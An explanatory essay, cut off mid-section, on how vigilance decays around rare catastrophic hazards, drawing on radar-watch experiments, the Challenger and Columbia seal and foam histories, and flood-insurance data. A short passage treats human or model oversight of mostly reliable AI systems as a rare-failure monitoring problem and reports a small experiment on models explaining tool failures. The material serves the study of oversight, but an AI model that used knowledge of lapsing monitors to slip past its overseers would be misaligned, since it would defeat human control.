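# Complacency and panic-neglect cycles in managing catastrophic risk

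## Complacency, vigilance and the problem of long quiet periods

Some hazards, such as dike failures, reactor meltdowns and pandemics, are rare but do enormous harm. Guarding against them takes work even in the years without a disaster, which are nearly all of them. The people who do that work tend to relax the longer nothing goes wrong, and governments tend to spend heavily after a scare and then cut back. Psychologists began studying the first tendency in radar operators during the Second World War. Sociologists, engineers and political scientists later found related tendencies in space agencies, design offices and legislatures.

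Vigilance, in the broad sense, is sustained effort to detect and prevent a hazard, including attention, money, staff, inspections and the willingness to stop work. Psychologists use the word more narrowly. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli. Complacency is less vigilance than the hazard warrants, caused by a run of good outcomes.

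A fall in effort is therefore complacent only when effort that was once adequate drops further than the hazard has. Countries were right to stop routine smallpox vaccination once the virus no longer circulated, and a plant that replaces a valve with one that fails a tenth as often can inspect the new one less often. Diagnosing complacency thus requires an estimate of the hazard as well as a budget or staffing chart. The human side is also hard to measure. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) classes complacency and vigilance among an operator's "hidden states", which engineers have to infer from behaviour.

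The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small rates add up. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 = 1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9%.

That is roughly one in twenty. A manager who holds the post for five of those years faces only about a 0.5% chance of seeing the catastrophe, and could neglect a good deal of protection without ever finding out. Nor does the quiet reveal much about the rate. If the true figure were ten times higher, 1% a year, the chance of 50 years without a catastrophe would still be 0.99^50, about 60%. (How people actually update on quiet years shows up best in the record of floods.)

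### Where vigilance decays

Vigilance can decay in the person watching a screen, in the organization running a risky system, and in the public that pays for protection. Researchers have studied this decay in individuals through controlled experiments lasting minutes or hours. For organizations and the public, the only evidence is historical, and it spans years or decades.

NASA's space shuttle programme is a case of decay in an organization. Its engineers and managers came to treat known faults as acceptable, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan named normalization of deviance. Organizations are also the focus in the cases of bridge designers who stretched successful designs to ever greater sizes, the custodians of nuclear weapons, the US Navy's submarine safety programme and AI developers dealing with their own incidents. The public and the politicians who answer to it are the main focus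 in the cases of floods, American environmental and nuclear-power politics, Dutch flood defence, attention to AI risk and pandemic preparedness. Money for pandemic preparedness tends to follow a panic-neglect cycle, surging after a scare and collapsing before the next one.

The sorting is rough because the levels depend on one another. A supervisor can relieve a tired watcher only if the organization has scheduled a second one, and a public agency can schedule one only if legislators keep paying for a post that seems to do nothing.

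### The vigilance decrement

British airmen in the Second World War flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar scopes for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. He began in 1943 and published his first results in 1948.

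Mackworth's Clock Test reproduced the tedium of the job. Volunteers watched a black pointer move round a blank white face, one step a second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. There were 12 double jumps in each half-hour of a two-hour watch, at intervals from 45 seconds to 10 minutes, according to Arrabito, Abel and Lam in *Methods For Mitigating The Vigilance Decrement In An Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task*. The chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent after 30 minutes and then declined more gradually. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments found it with other tasks, and typically at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

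Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A half-hour break after the first half-hour fully restored performance. A telephone message after an hour, asking the volunteer to try harder, improved performance sharply. A second display, used to warn volunteers that they were entering a danger zone and should expect more signals, had no effect. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) attribute the telephone call's effect to the interruption. On their reading of Mackworth, breaks and feedback on performance worked, but urging people to be especially attentive did not.

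The size of the effect depends on the task. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies and complained that researchers had assumed the decline more than they had established it. For signals that stayed in one place, he found the decline was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals, like Mackworth's pointer, produced larger declines. Teichner attributed the difference to tired eyes, but that cannot be the whole explanation because Mackworth also found a decline with sounds.

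Researchers still disagree about why observers detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. Signal detection theory, the standard statistical account of detection tasks, separates sensitivity (how well an observer can tell a signal from background) from the criterion (how much evidence the observer wants before reporting one). In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers' criteria become stricter during a watch, while J. Mackworth and Taylor concluded that sensitivity falls. Klein and Feltmate note recent challenges to the sensitivity account and take seriously a third possibility, that observers stop paying attention for a while. An observer who is daydreaming reports no signals and raises no false alarms, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

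The difference matters because rest can cure fatigue but may not reverse a stricter criterion. *Vigilance and Target Detection* suggests that observers may adopt a stricter criterion as they learn during the session how rare signals are. More rest would not remove that accurate belief. Mackworth's volunteers recovered fully after a break, however, which suggests that learning was not the only cause of their decline.

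### Missing what is rare

In the clock experiments the signal appears only briefly, whereas a radiologist's image stays up until the radiologist moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* stresses this difference, which means that a moment's inattention need not cause a miss. Rarity still causes misses when the image stays up. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered, overlapping, semi-transparent pictures, and found that they became disturbingly inaccurate when tools seldom appeared. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in a mock baggage-screening task of this kind, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate.

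Experts show the effect as well. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested mammographers on the same set of cancers twice, once mixed into ordinary clinical work and once in a batch where cancers were common. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* reports that the readers missed 30% in the clinic and 12% in the batch. Because the cancers were the same, difficulty cannot explain the gap. Detection can fall sharply at still lower frequencies. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study in which game players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

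*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people speed up when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses that they can correct if given the chance. Haste probably doesn't explain all the misses. Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that raised detection was adding short bursts of trials in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, and this also raised false alarms. In a 1994 study that Arrabito and colleagues cite, sonar operators did better when artificial targets were injected into their displays, so practice on planted signals may help in some jobs and not in others.

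Signal detection theory also shows why a sensible observer might miss more. Let p be the share of cases that contain a signal, and suppose that only errors carry a cost. An observer who wants to keep the total cost down should report a signal when the evidence favours one by more than

[(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

When half the cases contain a signal, the first factor is 1. In North American breast screening, with three or four cancers per 1,000 women, it is about 250 to 330. A reader would have to treat a missed cancer as at least 250 times worse than a false alarm to keep the threshold that suits an evenly balanced test. A reader who weighs the two errors more equally will require stronger evidence before flagging a case, and so will make few errors overall but miss a substantial share of the cancers.

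This is a small-scale example of complacency as defined earlier. As signals become rarer, it is reasonable for people to require stronger evidence before reporting one, up to a point that depends on how much harm a miss would do. When a miss means a catastrophe, habits that work well enough in ordinary searches lead people to report too rarely.

### Watching machines that rarely fail

Automation has made this kind of watching more common. Operators who once controlled a process by hand now supervise the equipment that runs it, and they have to catch its rare failures. Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine less as it proves reliable, and so to miss its failures. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) found that people in a flight simulator got worse over time at monitoring for automation failures. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) summarizes Parasuraman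 and Manzey's 2010 review as describing operators who do less monitoring and verification as the failure rate of a highly reliable system drops.

Some of that cutting back is sensible, because more reliable equipment needs less checking. But it can also cancel the benefit of the greater reliability. Suppose a machine fails in 1% of runs and its operator catches nine in ten failures, so 0.1% of runs end in an uncaught failure. Engineers then reduce failures to 0.2% of runs, but the operator, who now seldom sees one, catches only half. Uncaught failures still occur in 0.1% of runs, so the people who depend on the machine are no safer, even though it fails one-fifth as often.

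Supervising an AI system that usually works is a job of this type. Another AI model could do the watching, since it does not get bored in the way a person does. Mao offers limited evidence on whether a model's response to failures changes as they become rarer. Three small open-weight language models (models that anyone can download and run) made long series of routine calls to a software tool, which failed at rates from one call in five down to one in 10,000. Mao had expected the models' explanations to collapse at the rare end, but when the models had to explain every failure immediately, the explanations peaked at 28.4 words at a rate of one in 20 and settled at 17 to 19 words at the three rarest rates. When nobody prompted them, the models differed in whether they recognized the same event as abnormal. Word counts are a crude measure and these models ran on a laptop, so the result is weak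 support for giving the job to a model. The experiment also had no human overseer, so it does not show how people fare when they supervise AI agents for months.

### From half an hour to half a century

Mackworth's curve should not be extended from two hours to fifty years, because an organization can change its watchers every half-hour and a legislature does not tire the way an individual watcher does. The findings on rarity apply better, at least as a warning, because they do not depend on fatigue. An inspector who has never found a dangerous crack is in a similar position to the mammographer, and so is a minister whose predecessors all paid for an emergency stockpile that nobody used.

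If AI's dangers turned out to be lasting, staff, companies and governments would all have to stay vigilant at the same time. Staff would be reading logs and almost never finding anything wrong, companies would have to keep deciding whether to pay for checks that find little, and governments would have more pressing things to spend money on. It is unclear whether they would keep up the effort for decades if the danger lasted that long.

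To learn what keeps vigilance from decaying, we have to study places where it seems to have lasted as well as disasters. If investigators found that safety budgets had shrunk before each of twenty disasters, they still would not know how many organizations had cut their budgets without harm, or whether those that kept spending did any better. Nuclear weapons, the US Navy's submarines since 1963 and Dutch flood defence since 1953 should therefore be studied alongside the space shuttle and the neglected pandemic budgets.

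A clean record also deserves some suspicion, because it may owe a lot to luck. Even if the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, fifty years without one is more likely than not. It is more informative to check whether inspections continued, whether anyone ever stopped work, and what people changed after a near miss, an event that could have caused a disaster but by luck did not.

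## The Space Shuttle: how known faults became acceptable

NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing a crew when it launched Challenger on 28 January 1986. The vehicle broke up 73 seconds later, and all seven people aboard died. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to find out why. The Rogers Commission's *The Cause of the Accident* traces the loss to a joint between the two lower segments of the right booster rocket, where the seals failed and let hot gas escape.

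NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals. They discussed the damage at review after review and each time found a reason to keep flying.

### The seals, flight by flight

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed every "field joint" between segments. The second ring was a backup, and a layer of putty kept heat away from both. Another pair sealed the nozzle joint. According to the Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History*, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

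In a 1977 test, before the shuttle's first flight, internal pressure bent the joint open, although the designers had calculated that it would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable" in a 1979 memo. Thiokol did not think the opening would matter, and NASA certified the joint in 1980.

After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised the damage at the next flight readiness review, the series of meetings at which NASA and its contractors certify a shuttle for launch. A year later Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a part with no backup. Programme rules required a backup, so NASA waived the requirement in March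 1983, a week before the next launch. The official who signed the waiver remembered the booster as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. Several managers still believed that the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases, and kept citing it as a reason to fly.

Erosion returned in February 1984, and this time Thiokol defined an acceptable range for it, although the design did not allow for any erosion. Thiokol's analysis put the deepest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5%.

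The Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* gives the damage on each flight and the way managers described it at later reviews:

| Launch | Main damage found (depth in inches) | Description at later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Field-joint ring eroded 0.053 | None at the next review |
| February 1984 | Field-joint ring eroded 0.040, nozzle ring 0.039 | "Acceptable" |
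| August 1984 | Nozzle ring eroded 0.046, with soot behind it | "Allowable" |
| January 1985 | Field-joint ring eroded 0.038; heat reached the backup ring | "Acceptable risk" |
| April 1985 | Nozzle ring eroded 0.171, its backup 0.032 | "Closed" |
| August 1985 | Nozzle ring eroded 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| October 1985 | Nozzle ring eroded 0.075; gas passed two field-joint rings | "Within previously accepted experience" |
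| November 1985 | Nozzle ring eroded 0.039 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

After 1981, damage turned up far more often, and gas began to get past the primary ring before the ring sealed. But in the field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger, erosion before the accident never went deeper than the 0.053 inches seen in 1981. A manager who looked only at depth in those joints could honestly say that nothing new had happened.

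A safety check caused part of the increase. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked, and NASA raised the pressure because putty could hide a bad ring. The air blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas came through them during launch. At the nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% when the test pressure went from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, and to 88% at 200. Both organizations knew about the connection. They kept the higher pressure because it showed that the rings could seal, and the damage seemed understood because they could identify a cause.

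Two flights in 1985 should have cast doubt on this reasoning. The January launch was the coldest so far, with the rings at 53°F, and soot got past the primary rings in two field joints. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Its analysis filled 18 pages at one level of review but only one page at the top level, where nobody mentioned temperature. Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

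After the April flight, inspectors found a nozzle ring that had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that the limit applied only to rings that sealed, and that the high-pressure test would now catch any that could not seal. In July Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew. Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters in August. They asked for faster work on a fix and advised that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime.

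The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the previous night's telephone conference, when Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy objected that they were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. Lund testified that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", the reverse of the usual burden of proof. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard that the engineers had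 objected.

That night the managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and saw no pattern. As the Rogers Commission pointed out, they had left out the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had field-joint damage, against three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If damage had nothing to do with temperature, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300. (That figure flatters hindsight a little, since the dividing line comes from the same data.)

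### Did they drift or gamble?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan attributed the normalization of deviance at NASA to earlier departures from the agency's own standards that had done no harm. Contrary to her expectations, she found that managers had followed the rules. In her account, each time a sign of danger appeared, the people responsible for the joint formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. They then used the safe flight as evidence in the next review.

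Vaughan thought two features of NASA kept this going. One was a culture of production, in which engineers accepted schedules and budgets as a normal part of their work. She called the other structural secrecy, meaning that doubts get left out as information passes up through the layers of an organization, as happened when the 18 pages became one.

Some evidence supports the rival view that managers knew the danger and gambled to keep to the schedule. Mulloy admitted saying something the night before the launch about not being able to launch until April, though he said the usual quotation took it out of context. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "in order to accommodate a major customer". *The Challenger Accident*, in NASA's own history of Marshall, *Power to Explore*, summarizes the Commission as finding that managers knew, or should have known, that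 the joints were hazardous. That wording covers both explanations, because managers who gambled would have known the risk, while managers who had drifted into accepting it should have known but didn't.

What the participants believed therefore matters most, and the record on this mostly supports Vaughan, at least up to the night before the launch. Boisjoly himself testified that test data had given him a "comfort basis" for flying in ordinary conditions. The engineers who tried to stop the launch also used past survival as their standard. Their proposed limit of 53°F was the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, which had come back with soot behind its O-rings. Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was determined to launch at any risk.

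But not everyone accepted the drift. Leon Ray at Marshall had objected to the joint since 1977, and by late 1985 Robert Ebeling at Thiokol thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. Drift alone also doesn't explain the reversal on the night before the launch or the slow pace of the repair, but schedule pressure does. I think the two accounts are compatible. Grounding the fleet would have cost far more than another analysis, so the pressure influenced which conclusions people were willing to reach, even when they sincerely believed them.

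### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher chances and managers the lower. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one shuttle. Engineers also disagreed with each other about the main engines. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 and Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, while management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

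The 24 safe flights were weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates. At the engineers' figure of 1 in 100, the chance of 24 flights without a loss is 0.99^24, or about 79%, and at management's figure of 1 in 100,000 it is almost 100%. Earlier rockets provided better evidence. A NASA range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights, and Feynman judged that with great care a mature rocket might do slightly better than 1 in 100. The shuttle's full record supports the engineers' estimate. NASA lost two vehicles in 135 flights, and if management's figure had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

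Feynman also criticized the reasoning behind the erosion limits. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. He compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a bridge. The bridge was not designed to crack, so the crack shows that the design has failed, and the remaining two-thirds of the beam is not a safety margin. The formula for predicting erosion was also weak. Some of the data points used to fit it were twice the value on the curve and others were half, so if the formula predicted 0.090 inches of erosion, the actual figure could plausibly have been 0.180. No ring in the laboratory tests had sealed with more than 0.125 inches missing.

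Feynman found the same slippage in the main engines, where other teams worked on very different hardware. NASA had originally certified an engine for half the time that two test engines had run without failure. When cracks appeared in turbine blades, it set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the time at which the earliest cracks had been found, and later counted only a broken blade as a failure. Feynman conceded that the blades might be safe under these rules, but objected that nobody knew how fast the cracks grew.

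### Foam and the loss of Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing another seven people. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the foam problem had a history much like that of the seals.

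NASA's specifications required that the tank shed no debris that could endanger the vehicle or crew. Debris damaged Columbia on the shuttle's first flight, in 1981, and NASA replaced the damaged tiles. Over the next two decades, foam came off on most of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures. Because the shuttles hit by foam kept returning safely, managers began treating the damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam dented a booster. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later struck Columbia. Managers asked for a study but did not class the event as a flight anomaly, and they launched two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, before the study was due.

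Both times, people were reassured by earlier flights whose conditions differed slightly from those of the accident. The seals had survived warm launches, but Challenger launched in the cold. The foam had mostly struck heat-resistant tiles, but on Columbia it struck the carbon panels on the front edge of the wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing, and managers, who did not think foam could endanger the vehicle, turned them down. The Board noted that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, as Thiokol's engineers had to in 1986.

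The reforms after Challenger didn't prevent this. They fixed the booster joint, which never failed again, but NASA's reviews still treated a safe landing as a reason to accept the same damage again. NASA also set up a new safety office at headquarters, but the Board found that safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. It contrasted this with the Navy's submarine safety programme, which kept technical authority separate. A decade of cuts had also shrunk the shuttle workforce from roughly 30,000 to 17,000, and managers were working towards a fixed date for a piece of the International Space Station.

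### Why near misses reassure

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this habit by asking people, some of them NASA staff, to assess the manager of an unmanned spacecraft project. Everyone read about the same questionable decisions, and only the ending varied. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in the third survived a fault only because the spacecraft happened to be in a favourable position. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one who failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who had heard about earlier near misses were more willing to drive, although everyone had the same information about the odds.

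In later work with Matthew Cronin, they distinguished near misses seen as disasters that did not happen, which suggest resilience, from those seen as disasters that almost happened, which suggest vulnerability. In their hurricane scenarios, the first interpretation made people less inclined to protect themselves, and details that showed how close the damage had come reversed the effect.

Both readings contain some truth. The chance of disaster on a flight is the chance that a fault appears times the chance that the fault turns into a disaster. A near miss is evidence that the first number is higher than people thought and the second lower. Suppose that an analyst starts with no idea of either, and uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event seen k times in n trials as (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 24 flights with no faults, the estimated risk is

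1/26 × 1/2 ≈ 1.9%.

After 24 flights with seven faults and no disaster, it is

8/26 × 1/9 ≈ 3.4%.

So seven near misses should make this analyst almost twice as worried as a clean record would. The absolute figures depend on the crude starting assumption, but the comparison helps explain how normalization works. Once people take the faults for granted, the first number is fixed, and each further near miss only lowers the second. The seventh near miss then does look like good news, but only if the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and Challenger's was colder than those.

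### Spotting it beforehand

One objection to Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", is that people apply it only after a disaster. Engineers tolerate many anomalies, most of them harmless, and by 2003 NASA was flying the shuttle under thousands of waivers. The cracked turbine blades, for example, never caused the loss of a shuttle. If the term just means an accepted anomaly that later killed someone, it can't be used to predict anything. The same objection can be made against looser uses of the term, for hospitals and lately for AI developers.

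I think the objection is right about many uses of the term but wrong about the seals. Organizations have to revise their standards as they learn, so a revised limit proves little unless we know what came before it. Engineers did learn from the turbine blades. They eventually changed the shape, treated the surface and added insulation, and the new blades had not cracked by the time Feynman wrote. With the seals, the limit was revised to fit damage already seen, though nobody could say why some joints eroded and others did not. The 1985 approval cited the 1984 approval. As the damage became more common, it took up less space in the reviews, until the last one reported no anomalies at all. A reviewer could have seen nearly all of this in August 1985, and the Rogers Commission thought the briefing that month was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight.

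The same questions apply to NASA's Orion capsule, which came back from its uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 with pieces unexpectedly missing from its heat shield. In December 2024 NASA announced that gas trapped in the shield material had cracked it, and that the next mission would carry a crew and use the shield already built, but follow a different re-entry path. NASA handled this better than it had handled the seals, because engineers had reproduced the cracking on the ground and then changed the conditions that caused it. But NASA still decided to fly with a known departure from the design. A safe landing can't show whether that decision was sound. It would help more to know whether NASA had written down, before launch, how much damage would prove its explanation wrong.

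Nobody seems to have measured how well such signs work. Reviewers would have to judge a large sample of old waivers without knowing what happened afterwards, then count how many of the suspicious ones turned out to be harmless. These false alarms matter because an agency that stopped for every one would seldom fly.

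## Floods: how fast experience is forgotten

Floods are common enough for researchers to measure how quickly people relax after a disaster, whereas NASA lost only two shuttles, too few to measure this for its managers. Floods strike many towns on known dates, and there are records of how people respond, such as where they build and whether they buy insurance. Researchers can compare what people did in the years before and after each of many floods.

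### Building by the river

In *How long do floods throughout the millennium remain in the collective memory?*, Fanta, Šálek and Sklenicka (2019) used the founding dates of 1,293 towns and villages in the Czech lands. They picked seven extreme floods that struck Prague, on the river Vltava, between 1118 and 1845. For each flood, they measured how high settlements founded in the 25 years before it and the 50 years after it stood above the nearest watercourse. They compared the Vltava basin with the rest of the country, which served as the control. They also placed imaginary settlements at random on land that was still free. The real settlements nearly always lay closer to water than the random ones, so building higher meant giving up some of the benefits of being near water.

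In the 25 years after a great flood, people founded new settlements higher above the water than before. In the following 25 years, they founded them at about the old height again. Fanta and colleagues conclude that the memory of a flood depends on living witnesses and fades within two generations.

The results only partly fit that conclusion. Settlements also moved uphill in the control area, and by more than in the Vltava basin. The researchers' explanation is that most of these floods hit much of Central Europe, which is plausible but leaves no unflooded region for comparison. They also measured the share of new settlements inside the zone that a once-in-a-century flood would cover. This share could be calculated for only 252 settlements, and it did not differ significantly before and after floods. So people built higher, but not reliably out of reach of the next great flood. Some founders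 may have remembered the danger but decided that daily access to water was worth the risk of a flood every few generations, or they may have run out of safe land.

Someone who saw a flood at 15 was only 40 when the second generation of building began. People seem to have become less cautious while many witnesses were still alive, perhaps because the witnesses were no longer the ones choosing the sites.

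### Buying insurance and dropping it

American flood insurance provides clearer year-by-year evidence. The federal government created the National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, and households decide each year whether to buy or renew a policy. A flood does not raise the premium, so a jump in sales afterwards mostly reflects increased worry.

In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) compared flood insurance policies per person in US communities each year with the level in the year before a flood. His main panel ran from 1990 to 2007 and covered counties with 93% of the population, and he controlled for lasting differences between communities and yearly changes in each state. Take-up was flat before a flood, rose 8% in the year of the flood and peaked a year later at 9% above its earlier level. It then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish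 it from the level before the flood. Take-up rose and declined in the same way when a second flood hit the same community. The rise was no bigger after expensive floods than after cheap ones.

Insurance take-up also rose by about 3% in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. This was a third of the rise in flooded places, and it lasted about six years. Local stations in flooded markets carried more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. Within a television market, homeowners far from the water reacted as strongly as those nearby, and it made no difference whether the flooded county had a flood history like their own. That is hard to explain if homeowners were using the news to work out their own risk, and easier if the coverage simply made them think about floods.

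Take-up can fall without anyone forgetting, because people also move. Gallagher had totals for each community, not records of individual households. Take-up fell quickly in growing communities, which have more newcomers, and stayed fairly high in shrinking ones. But counties with heavy in-migration did not respond significantly differently from others. A model in which residents know only about floods since their own arrival often fitted the figures without any forgetting. The town is equally exposed whether residents forgot or never knew, but newcomers need information, while long-standing residents need a reminder.

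Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) tracked individual flood insurance policies in *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*. Of the 841,000 policies that households first took out in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight. The median policy that began between 2001 and 2006 lasted two to four years. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, and the next year the number of new policies rose from 849,000 to about 1.3 million, but fewer than half of those were still in force three years later.

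Moving house ends a policy, and about 16% of Americans had moved in the past year, so moves could explain at most a little over half of the 2001 buyers' policies that ended in the first year. The median stay in a home was five to six years, longer than the median policy, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first covers current residents and the second covers new policyholders. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues also found that households in high-risk zones kept their policies no longer than households elsewhere, even though the law requires many of them to be insured. Lenders often check for insurance when they issue a mortgage and may not check again.

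Some households do keep their flood insurance for years. Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* reports that close to 30% of single-family policies in 2012 had been in place for more than six years. That fits the earlier figures, since 25% to 33% of the policies that began in 2001 to 2003 also lasted more than six years.

Some cancellations are reasonable. Most premiums are 30–40% above the expected damage, because they also cover the cost of running the program, and a family short of money may have more urgent things to buy. But neither the price nor the flood risk changes much in the years after a flood, so a household for which insurance was worth buying in the first year would usually have the same reasons to buy it in the fifth.

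The decline was faster for insurance than for settlements. Part of the reason may be that policyholders decide every year whether to keep their coverage, whereas a village's founders choose its site only once.

### What quiet years should teach

Some decline in worry is reasonable, because a year without a flood is evidence that floods are rare. How much decline is reasonable depends on what else people know. Suppose that floods arrive independently at a constant but unknown yearly rate, λ. A convenient way to describe a starting belief about λ is a Gamma(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to

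λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ).

Its average is a/b. Seeing n floods in T years multiplies this density by a factor proportional to λ^n × e^(−λT). The result is another Gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b, so the updated estimate of the yearly rate is

(a + n) / (b + T).

The starting belief therefore counts as if people had already seen a floods in b years. Take a = 1 and b = 50, a starting estimate of 2% a year, and a river that has flooded four times in 200 years:

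| Record that people use | Calculation | Estimated yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 years, with 4 floods | (1 + 4) / (50 + 200) | 2.00% |
| The last 25 years, with 1 flood | (1 + 1) / (50 + 25) | 2.67% |
| The last 25 years, with no flood | (1 + 0) / (50 + 25) | 1.33% |

A town that remembers only 25 years overestimates the danger while it still remembers a flood. Once that flood drops out of memory, the town's estimate halves, although the true rate hasn't changed. A town that kept the whole record would also lower its estimate after 25 more quiet years, but only from 2% to 5/275, or 1.82%. That small decline is justified, but a larger one is due to forgetting unless something else has lowered the risk, such as a new dam upstream.

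Short memory also makes people overreact. One new flood doubles the forgetful town's estimate, from 1.33% to 2.67%, while a flood in the following year raises the estimate in the town with the full record only from 2% to 6/251, about 2.4%. Gallagher tested this idea on the insurance figures with a similar formula that treats each year as either flooded or not. When he gave every year since 1958 equal weight, the model predicted a smaller jump and a slower return to normal than homeowners actually showed. His best-fitting versions gave older floods less weight.

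Quiet years should count for more where no long record exists. Someone who starts from the same 2% with no other evidence should lower the estimate to 1/100, or 1%, after 50 years without a flood. This drop is as large as the forgetful town's, but it is justified because nobody has discarded evidence. Its size depends heavily on how firmly the starting belief is held. With a = 4 and b = 200, which also gives 2%, the same 50 years would lower the estimate only to 1.6%.

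The formula assumes that the flood rate stays constant, but on real rivers it may change. According to Masaryk University's *Flooding in Europe hit its peak at the turn of the millennium*, researchers identified nine periods of unusually frequent flooding in Europe over the past 500 years, including 1560–80, 1760–1800 and 1990–2016. If floods come in clusters, recent years are a better guide to next year than distant ones, and it makes sense to give old floods somewhat less weight. But those clusters lasted 20 years or more, so they would be a poor reason to relax within nine years of a flood. Gallagher also found no sign that big American floods tended to follow one another from year to year.

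### Small samples and hot stoves

People may neglect old floods because they judge danger from what they have seen themselves. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested the effect of learning this way in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They offered 100 students in Haifa choices between gambles for small sums of real money. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid before choosing one to play for real.

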